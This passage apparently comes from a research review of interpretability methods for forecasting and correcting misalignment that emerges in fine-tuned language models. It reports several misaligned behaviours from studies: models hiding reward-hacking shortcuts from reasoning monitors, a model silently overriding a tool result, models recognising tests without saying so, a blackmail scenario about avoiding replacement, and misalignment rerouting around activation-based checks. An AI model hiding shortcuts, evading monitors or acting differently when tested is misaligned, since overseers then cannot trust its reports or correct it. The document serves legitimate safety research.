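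The researchers ran each dataset through a model that had not been trained on it and projected the activations onto eight persona vectors. Within a subject, dishonesty scores rose with how wrong the data was, with a typical rank correlation of 0.80. But across all twenty datasets, dishonesty's correlation with later misalignment was only 0.05, compared with 0.55 for overconfidence and 0.78 for Machiavellianism. A developer would have had to know in advance which trait to check, and dishonesty would have been a natural choice for data full of false answers.

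The result for dishonesty is poor partly because the subjects start from different baselines. For example, answers about sport score low on dishonesty even when they are very wrong. The researchers used plain projections here, and subtracting the model's own answers might have removed some of this difference.

Their second experiment avoids the problem by teaching each false fact, such as that Britain voted to stay in the EU, in two ways. A model wrote both sets of training answers. Its instructions for the first set were to answer on the basis of the false claim and never admit that it was false. Its instructions for the second set described a coherent world in which the claim was true. The researchers removed these instructions before training. The first set made models more misaligned than the second for 11 of the 12 facts.

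Two text filters flagged at most about 2% of either set, although they flagged at least three-quarters of openly harmful advice. On the persona vectors for dishonesty, manipulativeness and the tendency to invent facts, both sets scored higher than true versions of the same answers. But the two sets scored about the same, so these scores separated false answers from true ones but did not show which set would do more harm. Only the sycophancy score was clearly higher for the more damaging set on each of the seven facts the researchers examined this way. They suspect that the higher score reflects the instruction to go along with a false claim, and do not expect it to identify the more damaging set when the data is written differently.

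A simpler measurement, which used only the model's output probabilities and not its activations, did better. Before training, the researchers gave the model multiple-choice questions and recorded how much probability it put on wrong answers like those in the training data. The lower that probability, the more misaligned the model became after training, with correlations above 0.8 in every subject on one set of test questions and above 0.7 on another. These figures are rough because each subject had only five levels of wrongness.

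### Forecasts on larger models and ordinary data

Instead of scoring the data for a trait, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to imitate the effect of training. They average the untrained model's activations over the training examples, then add a multiple of this average while the model answers test questions:

*h*′ = *h* + *α* × (mean *h* of the data).

They tested this on data that can give a model an odd preference despite seeming unrelated to it. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B, an open model, named each item when asked for a favourite animal, leader or place.

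| Item | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Two forecasts are close, one has the right direction but is far too low, and one is badly wrong. Keyword filters and filters that asked GPT-4o to judge the text found nothing in any of the datasets. The method is also faster than training, taking about 450 seconds for pandas instead of 2,519. But the researchers tried values of *α* from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, and a forecaster would not know in advance which value would work best. With a sample of four training examples, the forecast for Reagan was 17.6% when *α* was 2 but zero when it was 3, because the model's answers had turned into nonsense.

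In *Alignment Forecasting*, the broadest test of forecasts in 2026, Chen, Lee and colleagues asked whether fine-tuning would make a given failure, such as deception, significantly more common in a given model. Their benchmark has over 5,000 such questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. In their forecasting system, which uses no activations, a language model explores the dataset and rates how strongly and broadly the data encourages misbehaviour. A simple statistical model then combines these ratings with how often the failure usually emerges and how often the target model already shows it.

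In 80% of comparisons, the system ranked a case where the failure emerged above one where it didn't. These comparisons used stronger models and new datasets that were not used to build the system. Guessing would score 50%, and leading language models asked directly for a forecast scored 48% to 65%. The held-out models included GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, which are far larger than the models in most persona vector studies. The choice of dataset affected the outcome more than the choice of model, which is encouraging for methods that start from the data.

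Any claim that persona vectors help with forecasting should be tested against this system, just as an explanation should be compared with the guesses people make without it. Chen, Lee and colleagues did not include persona vectors in their comparison, and outsiders could not compute them for a closed model such as GPT-4.1. It is therefore still unclear how much activations add to a careful reading of the text.

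The results on ordinary data are weaker. The researchers used their forecasts to remove examples from UltraChat, a public collection of conversations that had already passed OpenAI's moderation filter. Models trained on what remained gave fewer misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions than models trained on the full collection. But removing the same number of examples at random sometimes worked as well, and the filtering had no clear benefit in simulated conversations.

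### Steering during training

If a developer forecasts that training data will produce an unwanted trait, they could discard the data, but it may also teach the model something useful. Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed a counterintuitive alternative, which is to steer the model towards the unwanted trait during training and remove the steering afterwards.

Suppose that 30% of the answers in the training data flatter the user, whereas the model does so 10% of the time. Ordinary training would change the weights until the model flattered more. If steering already raises its rate to 30%, the weights have no need to change in that respect, and without the steering the rate should fall back towards 10%. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give a more general version for training that rewards some answers over others. In theory, the best possible result of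 such training is

*p*new(*y* | *x*) ∝ *p*old(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/*β*),

where *p*old is the probability the model first gave to answer *y* for prompt *x*, *r* is the reward, and *β* sets how strongly training discourages change. When part of the reward comes from flattery, steering towards flattery builds that part into *p*old, and training has less to add.

Bhalla and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B by rewriting 5% of its training data to teach traits such as overconfidence and excessive formality. Steering during training substantially reduced these traits, though the amount varied by trait. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that uses a written instruction instead of a vector. The developer instructs the model to show the unwanted trait during training, and leaves the instruction out afterwards.

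Such methods can also prevent the model from learning what the developer wants. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) therefore used data that taught a wanted and an unwanted trait together. One dataset gave reckless advice about extreme sports in French, and the aim was a model that answers in French without becoming misaligned. Of the four existing methods compared across nine such tests, steering and inoculation prompting best balanced suppressing the unwanted trait with keeping the wanted one. Steering also worked in two of three cases where an instruction could not reliably bring out the unwanted trait, such as hate speech that the model refuses to write. The paper's own method, which trains a removable add-on to supply the unwanted trait, did better on average, but the uncertainty is too large to say by how much. Methods that suppressed more of the unwanted trait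 often lost more of the wanted one.

### Style and unnamed traits

A persona vector captures whatever differs between two sets of answers, which may include more than the intended trait. For instance, a model playing a villain also tends to write in a villain's style. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared persona vectors with individual features and found that a feature for elaborate and dramatic prose was among the ten closest to both the "evil" vector and the vector for inventing facts. Similarly, several features that OpenAI linked to misalignment respond to sarcasm or fiction. A forecast based on such directions could flag a collection of gothic novels and miss bad advice written in plain prose.

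Other evidence supports this. *Neural Transparency* found that the length of an instruction affected its persona scores. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 trait vectors and found that traits affecting overall structure and style were the easiest to steer. Vectors from one kind of task often worked much less well on another, such as writing emails. For some traits, the standard method doesn't work at all. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which covers 53 traits, needed additional methods to recover an "evil" direction in a model that treats such behaviour as a safety matter, probably because a model that refuses to play an evil character provides no answers to average.

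The more basic limit is that someone has to name a trait before a persona vector can be made for it, so vectors for flattery and dishonesty don't detect a fault nobody has thought of. Text filters share this weakness to some extent, and in October 2026 Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed that training data can pass safety screening and still misalign a model.

Sparse autoencoders partly avoid this problem, because their features exist before anyone chooses what to look for. Bhalla and colleagues used them on Dolci, a public dataset in which each prompt has a preferred and a rejected answer. They looked for features that were significantly more active in one group of answers than in the other, and treated each as a hypothesis about what training would teach. They found this way that training on Dolci made a model easier to trick into unsafe answers. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la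 Tour and colleagues ranked features by how much their activity on the training data changed during fine-tuning, without using any test for misalignment. The toxic persona feature and three sarcastic persona features were among the top 100 of 2.1 million. Someone would still have had to read through those 100 and recognise which mattered, and the researchers don't know whether they could have confirmed the choice without a test that already brought out the bad behaviour.

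## Corrections chosen by reading a model's features

Once researchers have worked out which features matter, they can try to correct the model by removing the bad ones. This also tests their explanation of how the model reaches its answers. If the explanation is correct, removing features that should play no part in those answers ought to improve the model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers improved a small classifier this way in 2024, and they have since blocked unwanted directions in language models during training. But other experiments show that knowing where a model holds information may not help researchers find where to change the model.

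### Removing gender from a classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, began with a classifier that had learned the wrong rule. They trained it to tell professors from nurses using short biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each job, it named the right profession 61.9% of the time, and its answer matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. These figures imply that it was right for about 99% of male professors and female nurses, but only about 25% of female professors and male nurses.

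Their correction method is called SHIFT. It starts by finding the features that affect the classifier's answers on the original, biased data. Write *a* for a feature's strength and *m* for the classifier's error. The feature's effect is the change in *m* when *a* is set to zero. Measuring this separately for every feature would take too long, so the researchers estimated it from the slope:

effect ≈ (0 − *a*) × ∂*m*/∂*a*.

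For example, suppose a feature for the word "she" has a strength of 2, and each extra unit lowers the error by 0.3. Removing the feature should raise the error by about 0.6. The researchers averaged the slope over ten points between *a* and zero to make the estimate more accurate.

This left 67 features. For each one, the researchers looked at the passages of general text that activated it most strongly and the words it made more or less likely. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant to a person's job, including some that promote female-associated language in women's biographies, and set all 55 to zero. As an optional step, they then retrained the classifier on the same biased data with those features still set to zero. The table gives the results on the balanced set, in per cent.

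| Classifier | Profession correct | Answer matches gender | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Features removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The corrected classifier was as accurate overall as one trained on balanced data, although the researchers used no labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. Correcting a model this way would be valuable where no balanced data exist. For instance, Marks and colleagues worry about language models trained on human feedback in situations where pleasing the overseer and behaving well always earn the same reward.

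Reading the features helped the researchers choose which ones to remove. For comparison, they used the labels in the balanced set to find the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender. Removing those gave the same overall accuracy as removing the features chosen by reading, 88.5%, but only 62.9% for the worst group. They also tried to apply SHIFT to neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used the balanced labels to choose 55 neurons, accuracy reached only 75.5%.

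However, the researchers had set up the gender bias themselves, so they knew what kind of fault to expect. Someone who didn't suspect a bias might have decided that a feature for female-associated words was relevant to nursing. The classifier was also built on a tiny language model, Pythia-70M.

Later studies support choosing corrections this way. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the task with a method that matched or slightly beat SHIFT, using fewer features and much less computing time. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) added a control by blocking equal numbers of two kinds of feature while training a medical model. Blocking features related to artefacts improved the model's predictions, while blocking features related to mortality made them worse, so the benefit depended on which features the researchers chose.

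### Blocking a direction during training

In 2025 Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes an unwanted concept while the model is still learning. If *v* is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1, each activation *h* becomes

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*.

Training then can't reduce the model's error by using that direction, so the model has to learn the task some other way. Steering with a persona vector during training has a similar purpose but works the opposite way, by supplying the unwanted trait so that the model doesn't have to learn it.

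Casademunt and colleagues tested the method on emergent misalignment, using a 32-billion-parameter model trained to write insecure code. An ideal correction would stop the model giving malicious answers to unrelated questions but leave it writing insecure code, since that is the task. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) compare the results with those of their own method, GRASP. The table leaves out incoherent answers. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

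| Method | Misaligned answers | Insecure code on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Concept ablation, directions from principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| Concept ablation, directions from a sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 92.3% |

Concept ablation clearly worked, but the model learned the task less well. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues think this is because ablation removes the concept entirely, including its legitimate uses. GRASP only stops training from increasing the model's reliance on the concept.

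GRASP trains the model twice. After the first, ordinary run, the researchers look at how each set of weights changed and find the strongest single pattern in that change, which has an input direction *v* and an output direction *u*. They then discard the trained model and start again. In the second run, they remove that pattern from every proposed change *g* to the weights:

*g*′ = *g* − ⟨*g*, *uv*ᵀ⟩*uv*ᵀ,

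where the angle brackets measure how much of the pattern *g* contains. The examples of insecure code involve many different vulnerabilities, but all come from the same malicious character. The character should therefore push the weights in a more consistent direction than the task does. The researchers prove that the strongest pattern approximates the character if this push is much larger than the task's and the task is varied enough.

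GRASP eliminated misaligned answers while keeping nearly all of the task performance, the strongest result of this kind from 2026. But the 800 test answers came from only eight questions, each asked 100 times, so a score of zero is weak evidence about other questions. GRASP did less well on other models. In a smaller model trained on bad medical advice, it reduced misaligned answers from 2.7% to 0.5%. In another trained mostly on right-leaning financial posts from Reddit, it reduced the rightward drift in answers about politics from 13.7 to 6.1 percentage points.

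GRASP is also weak evidence that explanations help people decide what to change, because nobody has to interpret the pattern it removes. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) come closer to the original idea by using features from a sparse autoencoder. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on bad financial advice. Much as OpenAI did to find the toxic persona feature, they then took the features whose activity changed most and tested them by steering. The final 20 features could make the original model misbehave when steered one way and improve the misaligned model when steered the other way.

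They then trained the original model again with an added penalty. For a feature whose activity rises with misalignment, the penalty is

*λ* × max(0, *z* − *z*original)²,

where *z* is its activity in the model being trained and *z*original is its activity in an untouched copy. A larger *λ* makes the penalty stricter. Nothing happens unless training raises the feature above its original level, and a mirror-image penalty covers features that fall with misalignment.

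Penalising the same 20 features worked on six kinds of training data. At one setting of *λ*, misalignment fell by 93% on average, incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the task fell by about 4%. The method offered a better trade-off than steering during training or inoculation prompting. Penalising random features did not help, and penalising features chosen only because they had changed most helped only partly.

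So the choice of features mattered here too, but the researchers chose them using steering experiments scored by a language model, without needing to know what any of the features meant. SHIFT keeps or removes each feature based on its interpretation, so it is better evidence that a readable explanation can guide a correction.

### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the seemingly obvious assumption that someone who wants to change a fact in a model should first find where the model stores it. They used GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts that it could state correctly.

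To locate a fact, they used a method called causal tracing. Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". In the paper's example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then copy activations from a few neighbouring layers of the undisturbed run into the noisy one and see how much of the probability returns:

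tracing effect = (*p*restored − *p*noisy)/(*p*original − *p*noisy).

If copying certain layers raised the probability to 0.5, for example, the tracing effect would be 0.54. A high value suggests that those layers carry the fact.

To edit a fact, they used ROME, a method that changes the weights of one layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

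edit score = (*p*after − *p*before)/(1 − *p*before).

If edits work best where a fact is stored, edit scores should rise with the tracing effect. At layer 6, the layer ROME normally edits, the correlation between them was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

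That comparison was not quite a fair test of causal tracing, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues found similar results with three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer explained an average of only 58.5% of the variation in these tests, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

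Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to do so. A transformer builds up information over successive layers, so an edit to one layer may override what another layer stores. Tracing may therefore correctly show where a fact is stored without showing the best place to change it.

The relationship was strongest when the edit was meant to make the model give the right answer despite the noise, which was the editing goal most similar to the tracing experiment. This may help explain why SHIFT succeeded. SHIFT estimates the effect of removing a feature, and someone then removes it, so the measurement and the correction concern the same change. Causal tracing measures the effect of restoring an activation, which is quite different from writing a new fact into the weights.

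The study used short factual prompts and older models that are small by today's standards. Hase and colleagues think interpretability will probably help with editing eventually. Still, a successful edit is poor evidence that researchers have found where a model stores something, because the same edit might have worked almost anywhere in the model.

### Side effects

Even when a feature is a good place to intervene, changing it may have other effects. Lee and colleagues argue that people therefore can't yet debug a model with features as they would debug a program. They say that changing one feature often affects several behaviours, and that the same change can work on one input and fail on a similar one. They add that several features may seem to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to tell which is the real cause.

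They also point out that the features an autoencoder finds depend on the text used to train it. If gender and profession always went together in that text, a single feature might represent both. Removing that feature could then fail to correct the bias in texts where the two don't go together. SHIFT partly avoided this problem because the researchers interpreted its features using general text, not the biased biographies.

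The side effects can be large. *Centered Ablation* (2026) tested how well removing a direction from Gemma-2-9B's activations makes the model comply with harmful requests. At half strength, 1% of the model's outputs collapsed. At full strength, half collapsed, and the model complied less often than at half strength. A modified method reduced the collapses at full strength to 1%, but still produced less compliance than the half-strength edit.

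A model can also score better on one measure because it has become less useful. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues removed the unwanted direction from the model trained on bad medical advice while the model was answering questions, rather than during training. This cut misaligned answers to 0.3%, slightly lower than GRASP achieved. But the model refused 65 of 800 general questions and properly engaged with only a third of the medical ones, so comparing misalignment scores alone would favor the worse correction.

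SHIFT also had a small drawback. Judging from the figures, accuracy for male professors and female nurses fell from about 99% to 92%, then recovered to 95% with retraining. Some loss was inevitable because gender had been a perfect clue to these people's professions.

*Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) tries to make interventions more consistent by collecting activations in several settings. It then splits a concept's direction into a part shared by all settings and parts specific to each. A developer could in principle intervene on the shared part alone, but would still have to anticipate which settings to include.

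### Training a model to look right to the tool

A developer who trusts a tool may be tempted to train the model until the tool finds no problems, which risks teaching the model only to pass the tool's checks. Something similar has happened with written reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run that put direct pressure on that text.

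Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details of the run, which was small and not part of any production model. Words associated with shortcuts, meaning ways to score well without doing the task properly, became 61% less common in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests the pressure made the model mention them less.

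The two increases compound. If the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and the number of shortcuts grew at the same rate as the signs of them, then the number it took without mentioning them in its reasoning would have roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459 out of 1,260. Someone monitoring only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

This result applies only partly to tools that read activations. A model can take a shortcut without mentioning it in its written reasoning, because that reasoning need not include every step of the computation. Activations are harder to falsify in this way, since the model computes its answer from them, and the information that leads it to take a shortcut must be somewhere in them. But a tool reads only certain directions in the activations, and training can move the information to others.

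In the BLOCK-EM experiments, misalignment gradually returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained their models for more than one epoch, even under strong penalties. It also returned when they froze the later layers, which the penalty did not reach, so its return did not depend on those layers learning to work around the penalty. It disappeared when they replaced the activations at the penalised layer with those of the original model. The information behind the misalignment must therefore have been present at that layer already, in directions that the 20 features did not cover.

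The autoencoder reconstructed the activations well throughout this training, so a routine check of the tool would not have detected the problem. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues saw a similar relapse when they used GRASP's procedure with a direction found from labelled answers. Misaligned answers rose from 0.6% after one epoch to 3.3% after two. There was no relapse after three epochs with GRASP's own direction, so rerouting is not inevitable, at least over that length of training.

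SHIFT's classifier did not go back to relying on gender either. After the researchers removed the 55 features, they retrained it on data in which gender still predicted every answer, yet its answers matched gender slightly less often than before. This is probably because they retrained only the simple classifier on top of the language model, so the language model's own weights could not change to represent gender in a new way.

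The risk is therefore greatest when training can alter the parts of the model that the tool reads. It would be safer to choose a correction with one tool and check the result with another that played no part in training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu did something similar when they repeated their search on a relapsed model. They found new features that could control its misbehaviour, and blocking these along with the original 20 kept misalignment lower. But they knew to search again because the model was openly misbehaving in ordinary tests. If it had learned to behave well in those tests, they would have had no such warning.

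## Turning activations into text with natural language autoencoders

Someone who finds a suspicious feature in a language model still has to work out what it means, usually by reading the passages that activate it. Two newer tools use another language model to explain activations in English. An activation oracle answers questions about an activation, while a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes one without being asked a question. Their output is much easier to read than a list of features, but readers are also more likely to believe it when it is wrong.

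### Asking questions about an activation

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made each oracle by fine-tuning a copy of the model whose activations it would read. The oracle's prompt contains a question and a row of placeholder symbols, as in "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, early in the oracle's computation, the researchers add an activation *v* from the model under study to the oracle's own activation *h*:

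*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v*/‖*v*‖.

The scaling gives the added activation the same length as the oracle's own, so activations from different layers have a similar influence.

The training data had about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about a chatbot's hidden instructions, such as what tone they called for. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations.

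These activations came from models without special fine-tuning, but the oracles could also read activations from fine-tuned models. In one test, models gave users hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The oracle's lead was smaller, 59% to 52%, for models that secretly followed coded instructions. Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often guess because they are not trained to express uncertainty.

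### From an activation to text and back

An auditor who questions an oracle about an activation may not know what to ask, and a question can suggest its own answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues found that rewording a question could change scores by 10% in oracles they had trained. When they asked one oracle about a model's answer to a query on electronic locks, it invented a story about memorable brand names. Their alternative, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), receives only the activation, so the auditor doesn't have to write a question.

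An NLA has two parts, both adapted from copies of the target model. The verbaliser receives an activation *h* in the place where a word would normally go, and writes a text *z* of four or five short passages. The reconstructor reads only *z* and tries to rebuild the activation. If *R*(*z*) is its attempt, training makes the following as small as possible on average:

‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖².

Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so the accuracy of this round trip stands in for the accuracy of the text. The researchers report it as the fraction of variance explained,

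1 − (average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²)/(average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²),

where *h̄* is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing *h̄*, and a score of 1 is a perfect copy.

The formula does not require *z* to be readable, and in some early runs the text became gibberish while reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to write these summaries from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. After the warm start alone, the reconstructions explain 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance.

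After the warm start, the verbaliser is trained by reinforcement learning. It writes several texts for each activation and becomes more likely to write the kind that helps the reconstructor reconstruct the activation. The reconstructor learns from the same texts by ordinary regression. A penalty for departing from the warm-start style helps keep the English readable. For the three Claude models in the study, training raised the fraction of variance explained to between 0.6 and 0.8.

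### Two puzzles from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another foreign language to prompts written entirely in English. Anthropic's researchers ran an NLA over one such prompt, which mentioned vodka. The NLA's texts referred to Russian even before the word "vodka", well before the model began its reply. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five conversations, each with a different foreign language, the texts kept mentioning the language the model would eventually use and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

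The model seemed to be treating small cues as evidence of the user's native language. The researchers suspected that it had learned this from faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched for such data and found it. A careful engineer might have guessed the cause from the replies alone. But the evidence of faulty data doesn't depend on the NLA being reliable, which makes this the best-supported of the published cases.

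In the other puzzle, a user gave the model an arithmetic problem and told it to use a tool for running code. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. According to the NLA's texts, the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and went back to that answer afterwards. An attribution graph supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they outweighed a feature for the tool's 92.

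Some of the texts also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues infer that the model registered the discrepancy without having planned to deceive anyone. The graph confirms where the number came from but does not test that inference. An auditor would most want to know whether the model meant to mislead the user.

### Editing the text to change the model

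The researchers also tested whether an NLA's text could predict the effect of an intervention. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's text for the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the results,

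Δ = *R*(edited text) − *R*(original text),

gave them a direction for steering:

*h*′ = *h* + *α*‖*h*‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖.

With a large enough *α*, the model stopped using "rabbit", and its most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The steering worked about half the time. Some of the other lines were muddled, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. It worked on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained on the layer where earlier research had located the planning, so the choice of layer may partly explain the failure on Opus 4.6.

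Steering towards "mouse" might simply make the word "mouse" more likely, whatever the model had planned. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's texts and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when they steered in a random direction. However, the model's tendency to give even numbers depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

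### Suspicions the model does not mention

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude has the chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. In one run it declined and did not mention a test, but an NLA text for its response included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from each response. They counted a transcript as showing test awareness if any of the 50 resulting texts referred to a test or benchmark. The table combines their figure for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with those in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

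| Transcripts | Share counted as aware |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Test for destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Internal use of Claude Code | 4% |
| Ordinary use of claude.ai | under 1% |

In the test for destructive actions, the model's own text never mentioned a suspicion. The 4% for Claude Code is two transcripts out of 50, and both were conversations about designing tests.

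These figures are useful for comparing kinds of transcript, but they don't show how strongly the model suspects a test. If each token had the same independent chance of counting, 26% of transcripts would correspond to about 0.6% of tokens, and sampling 200 tokens instead of 50 would raise the share of transcripts to about 70%. The method can also miss suspicion. On the blackmail test, it found suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it, partly because 50 tokens are a small part of a response several thousand tokens long. But even tokens next to an open statement of suspicion produced texts that did not mention it.

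Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when it should. It was usually higher on tests than in real use. Steering the model towards a representation of being tested raised the measure on all six tests they tried, and steering the other way lowered it. When Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to make them more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same on every one, though several of the changes were small enough to be due to chance.

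Šekrst and Geld accept that these checks reveal some internal state that differs between tests and real use, but object that the checks don't show that this state is a belief about being tested. A state that represented artificial prompts or the format of a benchmark would produce the same results. This is a realistic possibility, because one text counted as showing awareness read "consistent with swebench task format". A model could recognise a well-known set of coding problems and still behave as it would for a paying customer. To forecast its behaviour after release, a developer would also need to know whether the model acts differently when it doesn't suspect a test.

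### The hidden objective without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also reused the auditing game in which a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 secretly tries to please reward models. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover that the model's odd habits came from what it had learned about reward-model biases. Anthropic reports that the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when it had an NLA but no access to the training data. It succeeded in fewer than 3% without an NLA, even when it had other interpretability tools.

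In a typical success, the agent asked the model for a recipe, noticed unwanted chocolate in the answer and ran the NLA over it. Some of the NLA's texts linked the chocolate to "known reward model biases". The NLA's training data did not include the documents that had taught the model about these biases, but the NLA started as a copy of the model, so its weights already held some of that knowledge. This is a legitimate advantage, since a developer auditing its own model could also start an NLA from a copy of it.

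A bigger reservation is that the result depended on the choice of layer. The researchers trained this NLA just before the middle of the model, where an earlier study had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through, the depth used for most of their other work, mentioned individual habits but not what connected them. An auditor working with an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The NLA also did not help the agent find significantly more of the individual habits. When the agent could search only the pretraining data, which contained the documents about the biases, the search usually found the answer directly and the NLA added nothing.

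### Invented details

NLA texts often contain plainly false claims. For the couplet about the carrot, one text quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the prompt. The errors are usually related to the subject. For a passage about Korean history, for instance, the NLA named a historical source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than details, and that claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. They advise auditors to look for recurring themes rather than rely on a single statement.

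The training objective does little to discourage such errors. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took texts from an NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, changed one specific claim at a time, and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Only about 2% of the 1,517 changes made a detectable difference. The test is not very sensitive, so the true share is probably higher. But the reconstruction held up when Dingeto paraphrased the whole text and became much worse when Dingeto hid the content words, which suggests that it depends mostly on the text's gist.

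*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites a study that warm-started one NLA on sensible summaries and another on deliberately implausible ones. The two explained almost the same share of the variance (0.70 and 0.68), but judges found 7.6% of the claims plausible in the first NLA's texts and only 0.7% in the second's. This also shows that an NLA can reconstruct activations well while producing text that is almost entirely wrong.

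Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, made NLA texts substantially more accurate by adding a short final training phase in which a language model judge rewarded true claims about the source text and penalised false ones. When they applied the same pressure throughout training, the NLA avoided errors by producing vaguer texts. In both cases, the judge could check only claims about the source text and how it might continue, not claims about the model's reasoning.

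### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that even a perfect reconstruction would not show that a text explains anything. Suppose an NLA produces the text "this activation occurs with words like 'sorry' and 'unfortunately', and the model is deciding to soften bad news". The first half may be enough for the reconstructor to identify the activation. The second half describes what the activation does, but deleting it or replacing it with a false account of the same state might not make the reconstruction worse.

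Denamganaï proves a related result. Let *σ* be any rule that swaps texts one for one. Make the verbaliser write *σ*(*z*) instead of *z*, and make the reconstructor undo the swap before it starts. The rebuilt activation is then

*R*(*σ*⁻¹(*σ*(*z*))) = *R*(*z*),

so every reconstruction score stays the same. If *σ* exchanged "reward" and "penalty", for example, a human reader would learn the opposite of the truth from an NLA with a perfect score. No reconstruction score can therefore guarantee that people will understand the text correctly.

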